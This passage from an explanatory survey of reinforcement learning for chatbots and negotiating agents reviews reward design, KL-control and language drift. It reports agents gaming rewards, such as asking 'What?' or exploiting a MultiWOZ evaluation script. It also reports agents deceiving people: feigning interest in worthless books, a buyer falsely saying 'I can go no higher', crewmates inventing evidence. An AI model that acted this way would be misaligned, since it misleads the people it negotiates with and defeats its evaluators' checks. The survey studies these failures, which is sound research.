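
The similarity test covers the character's whole history, so it would catch the loop about Daniel as soon as an agent asked "How old are you?" again. It splits each sentence into overlapping pairs of written characters, then divides the number of pairs two sentences share by the total number of distinct pairs in the two. A sentence fails if the result is above 0.4. "How old are you" has 11 pairs and "How are you" has 8. They share 7, so the result is 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58. A character who has asked someone's age would therefore lose its reward for asking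 how they are. The rule probably works better in Chinese, where a pair of written characters is often a whole word.

A rule against all repetition also penalizes useful repetition. *Refine and Imitate* (2020), a paper on chatbots that try to persuade people, found that some repetition is necessary. Its rule lets the chatbot repeat a question the user hasn't answered or information the user asks for again, both of which would score zero under Kuaishou's test.

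Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) returned to the short window of 2016 in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*. They train a model to negotiate and pursue private goals in conversation, while another language model scores its progress. They multiply that score by one minus the overlap in word pairs between the model's reply and its previous one. In the loop about Daniel, no agent's turn shares a word pair with its previous turn, so the multiplier would stay at 1. Any penalty for the stalled negotiation would have to come from the scoring model.

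*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that conversations among groups of three language models still converge in meaning over time. The researchers tried to counter this with a reward that penalises a reply for being close in meaning to recent turns, to an early point in the conversation, or to the other agents' replies in the same round. The comparison with an early point covers a longer stretch of conversation than r₂ did. Training with this reward substantially raised measured diversity, but that measure, like the turn count in 2016, is close to what the training rewarded.

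## Chatbots rewarded for questions and cheerfulness, then tried on people

By the end of their 2016 study, Li and colleagues wanted rewards that came from people. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab partly did this in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They still wrote their own reward formulas, but most of these scored what a real person typed back to the chatbot. They put more than 40 chatbots online, some trained on film dialogue and some on Reddit posts, and over several months collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They then computed rewards from these recordings and trained new chatbots on them, with no further conversations until the final test.

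Users could also click an arrow to vote a reply up or down, but they rarely did. The researchers hoped to learn more from what people wrote than from the votes.

### Seven rewards

| Reward | How the researchers computed it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.5 if the chatbot's reply contains a question word, and 0.5 more for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's answer | 0.153 |
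| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | How positive the user's answer is | 0.142 |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
| Similarity | How close the reply is in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, shared out among the replies | 0.120 |

The sentiment score comes from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis goes with a text. Jaques and colleagues gave each emoji a positive or negative weight and added up the weighted predictions. They based several other rewards on psychology research that linked questions to good listening, laughter to solidarity, and matching another person's style to getting on with them.

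Jaques and colleagues warned that the question reward is "easily exploitable by the agent itself". The agent can earn the full reward by writing "What?", whereas it can earn nothing for laughter until the user writes something. They counted similarity among the rewards that depend on the user, but an agent can also raise it alone by repeating the user's message, as DialoGPT did.

A less obvious flaw of the length reward is that it would give most of the credit for a long conversation to whatever the chatbot said just before the user left. In a conversation of N utterances, utterance n gets a reward of N × γ^(N−n). The researchers set the discount γ to 0.5, so in a conversation of ten utterances, the ninth would get 5, the fifth 0.31 and the first 0.02.

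### Why old conversations mislead Q-learning

Basic policy gradient needs the agent's own replies. The MIT group had only other chatbots' replies, so they used Q-learning, which can in principle learn from anyone's actions. Here each word is an action. The agent estimates Q, the total reward it can expect if it adds a given word to the conversation so far, and corrects the estimate towards

reward + 0.5 × highest Q among the words that could come next

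Taking the highest estimate inflates the value. Suppose all 20,000 words in the vocabulary have a true value of 1, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 1.40, compared with about 1.15 if there were only ten possible actions, as in a simple video game. The agent picks the word it has overrated most and uses the inflated value to estimate the value of the word before it.

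An agent that is talking to people corrects this error when it says the overrated word, gets a poor response and lowers its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed set of recordings never gets that response, because the recordings don't contain the word in that context. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) and demonstrated it with a simulated robot. They trained two agents at once, using the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did far worse in every trial. When they gave an agent a million recorded steps from an expert, it soon moved away from the expert's actions towards untried ones that it overrated, and failed to learn the task.

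Fujimoto and colleagues addressed the problem by restricting the agent to actions that resemble those in the data. Jaques and colleagues adapted this to language by having the original language model propose words and the agent pick the one with the highest Q. They also tried a way to limit overestimates of Q that takes less computation. It runs the network five times with different parts switched off at random and keeps the lowest estimate.

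### KL-control

The main remedy in the 2019 study was a penalty for moving away from the original language model, the one trained to imitate recorded dialogue. The agent maximises

average reward ÷ c − KL(policy ‖ original model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log π − log p over the policy's replies, where π is a reply's probability under the policy and p its probability under the original model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards replies that are unlikely under the original model. The constant c, which the researchers set to 2, determines how much reward it takes to offset a given departure from the original model.

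For each word, the agent receives reward ÷ c + log p − log π. The log p term rewards words that are likely under the original model, which are also the words whose Q estimates are supported by data. The −log π term rewards keeping several options open, which counteracts the tendency to give everyone the same reply.

For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(reward ÷ c) and rescales the results so they add up to one. Here are three replies to "How are you?", with invented numbers and c = 2.

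| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Probability with KL-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fine, thanks." | 0.9000 | 0 | 0.768 |
| "Fine. And you?" | 0.0999 | 2 | 0.232 |
| "Where did you say to me?" | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0004 |

An agent that maximises reward alone always gives the third reply. With KL-control, the sensible question becomes more than twice as likely and the nonsense stays rare. But the penalty doesn't rule out the third reply, which would become as likely as "Fine, thanks." if its reward reached about 18.

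### What the crowdworkers thought

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the trained models for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They scored each chatbot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35.

The chatbot trained by plain Q-learning, called Batch Q, asked a question in every turn and always reached the limit of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks). It answered "hey, what's up?" with a string of fragments that began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and its next turn began "where did you say to me?" A KL-control chatbot answered the same greeting by saying that it was glad to see the user and "so happy that you're not alone".

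That cheerfulness appeared in all the models trained on these rewards, though none of the reward formulas directly rewarded it. The researchers noticed it only afterwards, then wrote lists of polite, supportive and cheerful phrases to measure it. Jaques and colleagues presume that kind remarks had drawn positive answers in the recordings. The chatbot trained only to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. A reply such as "that's very nice of you" gets a positive sentiment score even if the user is only being polite after the chatbot has said something odd.

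The 2019 study compared the trained chatbots with each other and left the original model's ratings out of its tables. It acknowledged in a footnote that reinforcement learning had raised the rewards earned by people's answers but not the chatbots' quality ratings. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen et al., 2020) reported the missing ratings.

| Chatbot | Fluency | Diversity | Total |
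|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 |
| KL-control, best version | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 3.24 | 3.42 | 13.98 |
| Batch Q | 2.36 | 2.20 | 11.91 |
| Batch Q, lowest of five estimates | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| Choice among words the original model proposes | 1.87 | 3.13 | 10.58 |

The best version of KL-control replaces the "highest Q" in the update with a smoother average over all words, which inflates the estimates less. It scored 2.76 points above Batch Q and 3.92 below the model it started from, and the 95 per cent intervals for it and the original model don't overlap. Batch Q's five averages add up to 10.92, not the reported 11.91, so its total may be a misprint and it may belong one place lower. The scores were poor overall, with the best trained chatbot averaging less than 3 out of 7 per question.

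The rewards did not match people's ratings even among the KL-control models. In a comparison of each model's ten best conversations, the version with ordinary Q-learning earned the most reward and drew the most words from users, but people gave it a lower total rating.

### The reward or the overestimation?

Batch Q's behaviour has two possible sources, a formula that rewards the wrong thing and a learning method that overrates words it has never tried. The formula could explain the questions, since one question word and one question mark earn the full bonus whatever the user says next. It doesn't explain the 30-token replies or the broken English, because none of the seven rewards favours either. Both are what one would expect if the learning method's inflated estimates led the agent to choose strings of words nobody had used.

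The researchers also trained eight chatbots with KL-control, each on a single reward signal. The one rewarded only for asking questions had the highest fluency score of the eight, 4.31, and its total score of 14.71 was about the same as that of the model trained on all the signals. So the easiest reward to exploit did no special damage when KL-control discouraged the agent from drifting away from English. By contrast, taking the lowest of five estimates, which addresses only overestimation, barely changed fluency (2.46 against 2.36).

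This doesn't fully settle the matter, because KL-control both keeps the agent among words with reliable estimates and penalizes exploits that need strange language. The five-estimate method may have failed because overestimation wasn't the main problem, or only because five runs of one network do little to correct it. Nobody in the study trained Batch Q with a reward for questions alone or a reward that left questions out, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. Fresh conversations, which soon correct bad estimates, would also have helped, and Saleh and colleagues did have them.

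### The second attempt with more data

In 2020 Jaques and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,179 exchanges, after removing profanities, one-character messages and other unusable input. They also chose the rewards more carefully, computing 30 candidate scores for each recorded reply and checking which were higher for replies that users had voted up. Conversation length was not higher for those replies, so they dropped it. They kept the reward for asking questions but lowered its weight to 0.10, and they gave the rewards for avoiding repeated words a total weight of 0.30.

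Eighty new crowdworkers gave 600 ratings, this time after at least six turns. Batch Q fell to 8.70, with 1.15 out of 7 for diversity, so nearly everyone gave it the lowest possible mark. The better KL-control model got 12.18 and the original model 16.03. But people's answers to the KL-control models contained more laughter and positive sentiment than their answers to the original, so the training had increased the kinds of responses it rewarded.

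Diversity made up the largest part of the gap, at 2.65 against 4.05. All the reinforcement learning models repeated themselves more than the original, even though nearly a third of their reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suggest that there was still too little data, and that the models had settled on the narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the recordings.

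The chatbots trained on a single signal give some idea of which formulas were useful. The researchers trained them with the smoother version of KL-control in both years, but the original model and some of the formulas changed between the two.

| Training signal | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Not repeating itself | – | 15.48 |
| User's sentiment | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
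| Word overlap with the user | – | 14.60 |
| Users' votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 |
| All rewards together | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Original model | 18.59 | 16.03 |

Most of these scores have a margin of 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the order in the middle means little. The 2019 models rewarded for words elicited, improving sentiment and conversation length all scored between 13.5 and 13.7. Rewarding similarity in meaning did badly twice, and rewarding the chatbot for sounding cheerful was the worst single signal in 2020. No reward formula in either year produced a chatbot that people rated above the one that had only imitated recorded dialogue. In 2020, every chatbot trained on a single signal also beat the one trained on the whole mixture, which is odd because a mixture should be harder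 to exploit. The researchers don't explain why it did worse.

### What became of the penalty and the signals

KL-control has lasted much longer than these chatbots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training language models on people's comparisons of texts, took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues. By 2026 the penalty was a standard part of this kind of training, in which a network learns to predict human preferences and the language model then learns to write text that the network scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the penalty is used because the policy might exploit the network's errors. The overview multiplies the KL term by a constant, while the 2019 study divided the reward by a constant, but the trade-off is the same.

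The weakness in the invented example, where nonsense earns a reward of 18, has a real counterpart. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work showing that the KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough to ignore. The paper itself proposes compressing the reward into the range from 0 to 1, so that a reply cannot outweigh the penalty with an extreme reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward. It reports better results than with the KL penalty, because reward networks were more accurate for these solutions.

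Learning from users' own words has had more mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two large collections of real chats with language models. Training on the content of that feedback, such as a request for clarification, helped on short test questions but not on longer and harder ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no reward formula, so nobody has to decide in advance that laughter, for example, is good. If a user asks for "YES or NO" and complains on getting a whole sentence, the method compares the probability the model gives each word of its answer before and after it reads the complaint. Training then favours the words that the complaint made more likely. The method depends on the model understanding the complaint.

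### Rewarding the plan behind a reply

Saleh and colleagues, some of whom were also in the 2019 group, used no recorded exchanges with users in the reinforcement learning stage. Their chatbot talked to a fixed copy of itself, starting from an opening line in a collection of 109,000 Reddit conversations. Each spoke three times, because longer simulated conversations tended to wander off the subject. Policy gradient then used the rewards these conversations earned, which avoids overrating words the chatbot hasn't tried.

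All five rewards scored what the chatbots wrote. The weights were 0.5 for not repeating words from earlier turns, 0.25 for asking questions, 0.15 for positive sentiment, and 0.05 each for similarity and low toxicity. A classifier trained on 160,000 labelled comments measured toxicity. The repetition penalty ignored question words and very common words such as "you" and "do", so a chatbot could ask "What do you do?" in every turn without being penalised.

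The researchers first trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The one that learned word by word from the question reward quickly settled on a single question and kept asking it. People who tried it rated it 4.08 out of 7 for fluency and 2.45 for diversity. This roughly fills in the comparison missing from 2019, though the models and raters differed. The question reward is enough to produce a chatbot that asks the same thing every time, even without overestimation. Its English is sound, however, unlike Batch Q's.

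Saleh and colleagues' own method also applies the reward to the numbers that the network draws before it writes a reply. The network reads the conversation and produces the mean and variance of a bell curve for each of 600 numbers. It then draws a number from each curve, and together these numbers serve as a rough plan for the whole sentence. Because each draw is random with a known probability, policy gradient can train the plan in the same way as the choice of words. Suppose that one of the numbers has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the network draws 0.8, and the reply earns a reward of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the mean moves by 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.16 towards 0.8, which makes similar plans more likely. A version that trained the plan and the word choices separately did worse.

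Trained with the question reward alone, this chatbot asked one user "what do you do for fun?", followed up with "what do you like to do in your life?", and then said it was in the same boat instead of asking another question. People rated it the best of the ten single-reward chatbots and the one with the repeated question the worst. Their published totals, on four scales this time, are 14.14 and 9.80 out of 28. The separate scores add up to about 1.4 more than each published total, which doesn't change which chatbots came first and last.

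During training, the word-by-word chatbot earned more of the question reward than the one that learned to plan, but people preferred the planning chatbot. They also talked longest to the one they liked least, for an average of 12.98 turns against 11.68. The longer conversations may only show that people answer when asked a question, although developers of social chatbots often treat conversation length as a sign of interest.

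Chatbots built on current language models also ask too many questions, though the cause may be different. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots can manipulate their users, lists excessive follow-up questions under "interaction padding", a pattern that prolongs the conversation to benefit the system.

Saleh and colleagues expected a mixture of rewards to be harder to exploit. A second test, in which people rated chatbots trained on all five rewards, fits that expectation better than the 2020 results do.

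| Chatbot | Total (4–28) | Length of chat |
|---|---|---|
| All five rewards, with planning | 14.49 | 12.84 |
| Original model | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| All five rewards, word by word | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Transformer trained by imitation | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| The 2019 KL-control method | 11.17 | 11.44 |

The planning chatbot was the only one in these experiments whose rating rose after reinforcement learning. The gain was 0.22 points on a scale 24 points wide, and the researchers published no margins of error, so the safer conclusion is that the training did not lower the rating. Training against toxicity also cut the share of the chatbot's replies containing a swear word from 1.5 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent.

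### Choosing a reply instead of writing one

Exploits such as "where did you say to me?" are possible only if the agent can write any sentence. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier system from Montreal, MILABOT, whose policy can only pick among replies proposed by 22 separate programs. Some of these look up facts, some search old Reddit comments, and one is a descendant of ELIZA. The team entered MILABOT in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that people talk to through its speakers.

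The team first paid crowdworkers to score proposed replies from 1 to 5 and trained a network on about 200,000 scores. They then trained one policy by Q-learning in a much simplified conversation with a simulated user. The simulation tracks only the type of the user's last message (a greeting or a request, for example), whether its tone was positive, and whether it had any content beyond common words. At each step, the simulation fetches a recorded conversation that matches this description, and the policy picks a reply. The crowd-trained network supplies the reward, and another model predicts the type of message that comes next. Consecutive steps can come from unrelated conversations, so the policy has little chance to learn how to stay on a subject.

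In the summer of 2017, Serban and colleagues randomly assigned Alexa users to different policies and asked them for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation. In the first test, the policy trained in simulation averaged 3.15, the best of six. The other five, which included a simple handwritten rule, averaged between 2.74 and 2.86, and the average for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92. Serban and colleagues report that the lead was statistically significant, with about 200 scores per policy.

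The result didn't hold in the next test, which had about 600 scores per policy. The simulation-trained policy got 2.92 and lost to one trained directly on more than five thousand real conversations and their scores, which got 3.06. In a third test, the simulation-trained policy got 3.06 and the other got 3.03. Weighted by the number of scores, both average about 3.0 over the three tests. The simulation-trained policy took more risks, preferring replies that had more content but could also go badly wrong. Serban and colleagues point out that the users were changing too, since the school holidays were ending and more people had tried rival chatbots by then.

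## Negotiating agents that drifted away from English

Chatbot developers have to guess what makes a conversation good, but bargaining is easier to score because each side ends up with something that can be counted. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook's AI research laboratory to bargain in English, with a reward based only on the points they won. In one version of the training, the agents stopped using English. The study became famous through an incorrect news story that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm after they invented a language.

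### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls. Each player also has a private list of what each item is worth to them, and the items together are always worth 10 points. The researchers chose the values so that the two players could never both get all 10. The players exchange messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the two entries differ, both players score zero. After ten turns they may give up, in which case both also score zero.

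Paid workers played 5,808 of these games with each other. They agreed on a deal in 80 per cent of them and averaged 6.0 points. Lewis and colleagues trained a network to predict every word of the recorded games, including the other player's, from one player's point of view. This imitation model wrote fluent messages but accepted poor offers too readily.

The researchers tried two ways of making it bargain harder. The first was reinforcement learning. The learning agent started as the imitation model and bargained with a second copy of that model, which played the user and never changed. After each game, every word the agent had written received a reward of

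0.95^(words still to come) × (agent's score − average score so far)

Suppose the agent scores 8 when the average has been 5. The last word gets a reward of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets 3 × 0.36 = 1.1. After every four such updates, the researchers made one imitation update on the human games to preserve the agent's English.

The second method was planning, which needs no extra training. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages. It simulates the rest of the negotiation five times for each draft, writing both players' lines, and sends the message with the highest average score. Planning helps because the imitation model is biased towards accepting offers, much as the subtitle model was biased towards "I don't know". This bias arises because there are only a few ways to accept an offer but many ways to make a counter-offer.

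### The scores with a model and with people

In this table the agent's average score comes first and its partner's second. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Agent | With the imitation model | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
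| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the simulated partner, the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning won about twice as many points as its opponent. With people its average fell to 4.6, slightly below the imitation model's 4.7. It averaged 8.0 points in the deals it completed with people, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, but 43 per cent of its negotiations with them ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had beaten imitation in negotiations with humans, which is true only of completed deals. Planning on its own was the only method that raised the average score with people.

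The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand in every turn. This worked on the simulated partner, but human workers often accepted zero points rather than give in. They had been told that their opponents were human, and few seemed to suspect otherwise, so they were probably reacting as they would to a stubborn person. Planning had the same weakness as reinforcement learning, because the agent used the imitation model to predict what the person would say next.

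Agents also frustrated people by beginning a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human games such messages usually came at the end, when partners rarely kept negotiating. A simulated partner trained on those games would probably accept whatever followed "Deal".

### Pretending to want the books

In one game the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It first offered the human the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. When the human refused, the agent asked for only the hats. The human accepted, and the agent got 10 points to the human's 6.

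Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this tactic and wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The agents could learn it because the reward counted only the final points and didn't penalize a false show of interest. An agent doesn't need any idea of what its opponent believes to do this, because it only has to choose messages that led to good deals in practice or in its simulations. Asking for too much at the start is an ordinary way to haggle, and the researchers didn't report how often the imitation model also asked for worthless items, so it is hard to know how much of the tactic came from training for points.

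### What happened when both agents learned

Lewis and colleagues kept the second agent fixed because the two agents drifted away from human language when both were learning. In *Deal or no deal*, a blog post about the research, Facebook wrote that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". For example, according to Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, one agent would write something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and the other agent could have the rest.

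The *Telegraph* ran the headline "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many other reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear. According to Kahn, the researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training set-up and continued the research. A Facebook spokesperson similarly said in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the private language wasn't what the researchers had set out to study and was affecting the experiment. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity" in a Facebook post quoted in Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*.

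### Why the English wears away

Researchers call this loss of normal human language "language drift". The reward in the negotiation game depends only on the final score, not on the wording. As with the 2016 chatbot, a good result makes everything the agent wrote more likely, including accidental repetitions, and a bad result makes all of it less likely, including good sentences. The English therefore changes by accident, and since most strings of words aren't English, most of these changes make it worse.

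A fixed partner that has seen only human messages can keep an agent from drifting away from English. If the agent writes "i i i balls" by mistake, the partner may misread it, and the two may then enter different deals and score zero, which makes the phrase less likely. A partner that is also learning will be rewarded for any reading of the phrase that leads to matching entries. Once it has learned one, the phrase works as well as a correct sentence, and the agents have no reason to go back to English. Kahn calls the shorthand efficient, but the researchers gave no reward for short messages, so we know only that it worked.

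Fixing the partner doesn't fully prevent drift, because the fixed partner may also accept odd messages. Lewis and colleagues measured how well each model predicted human messages using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Even with a fixed partner and regular imitation updates, reinforcement learning raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86, though they point out that the agent's different bargaining choices could account for some of the rise.

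One remedy is to add a reward for text that is probable under a language model, an approach similar to KL-control. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tests this on agents that pass a sentence through an intermediate language. The extra reward preserved some of the syntax but not the meaning, and the agents overused common grammatical words. Training the agents to keep their sentences tied to images best preserved both syntax and meaning. In a negotiation, a penalty on improbable text might keep an agent writing "I'd like three balls" without preventing "three" from coming to mean two.

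### Rewarding the choice of a move

Another approach is to let the reward change what the agent decides to do but not how it writes. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) did this with fewer than ten types of move, such as a greeting, a question or a price proposal. Simple rules convert each incoming message to a move, and the policy chooses the next one, for example "propose 150". A separate program then finds a suitable sentence written by a person and fills in the price, so reinforcement learning cannot damage the grammar. Task-oriented systems had long used handwritten action sets in a similar way.

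The researchers tested this on the book, hat and ball game and on 6,682 new dialogues in which paid workers haggled over real items from the classified advertising site Craigslist. They trained one agent to maximise its own gain. On the Craigslist task, its reward was 1 for a deal at its target price, 0 for a deal at the midpoint between the buyer's and seller's targets, and −1 for no deal. People then chatted with the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

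| Agent | Craigslist | Books, hats and balls |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Chooses words, imitation | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chooses words, rewarded for own gain | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chooses moves, imitation | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Chooses moves, rewarded for own gain | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Chooses moves, imitation plus handwritten rules | 3.6 | 4.2 |

On the Craigslist task, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of what the word-level agent said when trained for its own gain. It usually opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. He et al. left out the imitation updates that Lewis et al. used, so this agent had less protection against drift than Lewis et al.'s 2017 agents.

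The move-level agent stayed grammatical but was just as stubborn. On Craigslist it reached a deal with people only 22 per cent of the time, although it got its target price when it did. If each failure counts as −1, its average reward was 0.22 × 1 − 0.78 = −0.56. The same kind of agent trained only by imitation reached a deal 84 per cent of the time with an average gain of 0.06, for an average reward of −0.11. So reinforcement learning lowered the reward it was meant to raise when the agent bargained with people. He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated partner, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

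The agent with handwritten rules did better. On Craigslist it split the difference in its counter-offers, reached a deal 75 per cent of the time and gained 0.23 on average.

### Letting the network invent its own moves

Dialogue moves are hard to write by hand for complicated conversations. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) describes a network that learns its own. One part of the network takes in the conversation and chooses a plan made of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, which allows about ten trillion plans. Another part turns the plan into a reply. Both parts first learn by imitating recorded dialogues, and then reinforcement learning changes only the part that chooses the plan. Choosing plans instead of individual words makes it easier to work out which choices led to the reward, since a dialogue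 with ten replies of fifteen words involves 150 word choices but only ten plans.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with word-by-word reinforcement learning on the 2017 negotiation game and on MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 recorded dialogues in which people use services such as train booking. They had no simulated user for MultiWOZ, so the agent rewrote the assistant's replies in recorded dialogues and left the user's lines unchanged. A script counted a dialogue as a success if the replies gave a recommendation and the information the user asked for.

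| Measure | Words, before | Words, after | Plans, before | Plans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation score | 3.75 | 7.61 | 2.65 | 7.27 |
| Negotiation perplexity | 5.23 | 8.23 | 5.35 | 6.14 |
| Distinct negotiation replies | 109 | 5 | 58 | 202 |
| MultiWOZ success | 61.0% | 79.1% | 57.4% | 79.2% |
| MultiWOZ perplexity | 3.98 | 17.11 | 4.05 | 5.22 |
| MultiWOZ BLEU | 18.9 | 1.4 | 19.1 | 12.8 |

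After training, the two methods earned similar rewards but produced very different language. In the negotiation game, the word-level agent used only five different replies across 200 test scenarios. It kept insisting on a hat and a ball until the simulated partner agreed. It did this even though its training included one imitation update for every four reward updates, as in 2017.

On MultiWOZ, the word-level agent learned to exploit the evaluation script by stringing together placeholders for train numbers, days and places. Its success rate was close to the 82.3 per cent that human assistants achieved in the recorded dialogues, but its replies were useless to travellers. Adding one imitation update for every hundred reward updates made the replies readable again but limited the success rate.

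Choosing plans reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, since BLEU still fell by about a third on MultiWOZ. Leaving the writing part unchanged helps only while the plans resemble those it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues used plans made of continuous numbers instead of symbols, reinforcement learning was unstable and the model often broke down. They suspect that the agent had begun choosing plans that were absent from the writing part's training. All the scores come from a simulator or a script, so we don't know whether people would have found the agent with 202 replies any less stubborn than the 2017 agents.

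### Language models trained together

Today's language models start with a far better command of English, but they can lose it in the same way. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on a five-player version of the game *Among Us*, in which four crewmates use what they have seen and a group chat to work out which player is the killer. When the researchers set the KL penalty too low, the crewmates' messages became random within a few rounds of training.

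When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped talking and voted out anyone who spoke. The killer didn't know this convention and kept talking, so the crewmates won nearly every game at first, but the trick would fail against a quiet killer or with a talkative crewmate. The researchers solved the problem by preventing one crewmate from learning, much as Lewis and colleagues had done with the second negotiator. In the final version, the crewmates talked but sometimes made up evidence to get the real killer voted out.

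Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided the problem by training only the buyer. The buyer is a language model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller is another model whose offers a program checks, so that it cannot sell below cost. The reward for a deal is

(buyer's budget − price) ÷ |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

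and ending without a deal earns zero. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while the sellers kept walking away. It then raised its offers a little and became more persuasive. In one example it had a budget of $56 and opened at $10. It eventually offered $30, said "I can go no higher" and got the item. As with the worthless books in 2017, the reward made the false statement profitable.

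Training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.01 to 0.77 with the kind of seller it had trained with. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned 0.41. The drop alone doesn't show overfitting, since GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer also fell by about half, from 0.40 to 0.18, with the same tougher seller. With a seller told to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer earned 0.12. Liu and colleagues tested it only with other models, and the 2017 agents had also seemed much better before they were tested with people.

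Drift can also happen without a second agent. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers often reward only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that this reward sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas imitation training does. The reasoning only has to be usable by the model that wrote it.

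To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems. They showed parts of each model's reasoning to other language models and asked them to guess that model's answer. For two of the models, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. It was also harder to follow for copies of the same model trained separately with the same rewards, which suggests that each copy had drifted in its own direction. The third model showed almost no difference. It could solve many of the problems before training, so it had less need for new ways of reasoning.

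Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this as a sign that readable reasoning may have to be sacrificed for performance. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because they measure drift by how much probability a model gives to everything people might write. By that measure, a model that always gives one correct answer in perfect English has drifted infinitely far. They haven't yet tested how much reward a model would lose by keeping its reasoning readable.

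## The agenda-based user simulator and the reward for task success

The negotiating agents could drift away from normal English because the reward affected their choice of words. Researchers had been training task-oriented systems since the late 1990s without this problem, because the policies in those systems chose abstract acts instead of words. Those systems had other faults, which came from the programs that simulated the user and from a reward based on little besides success and speed.

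### Slots and dialogue acts

A booking system has to collect a fixed set of details, called slots. In a restaurant search, the slots include the type of food, the area and the price range, each with a list of possible values. A dialogue act represents the meaning of a turn as a type and some slots. "I'd like an Italian somewhere near the museum" becomes inform(food = Italian, near = museum), and "What is the phone number?" becomes request(phone).

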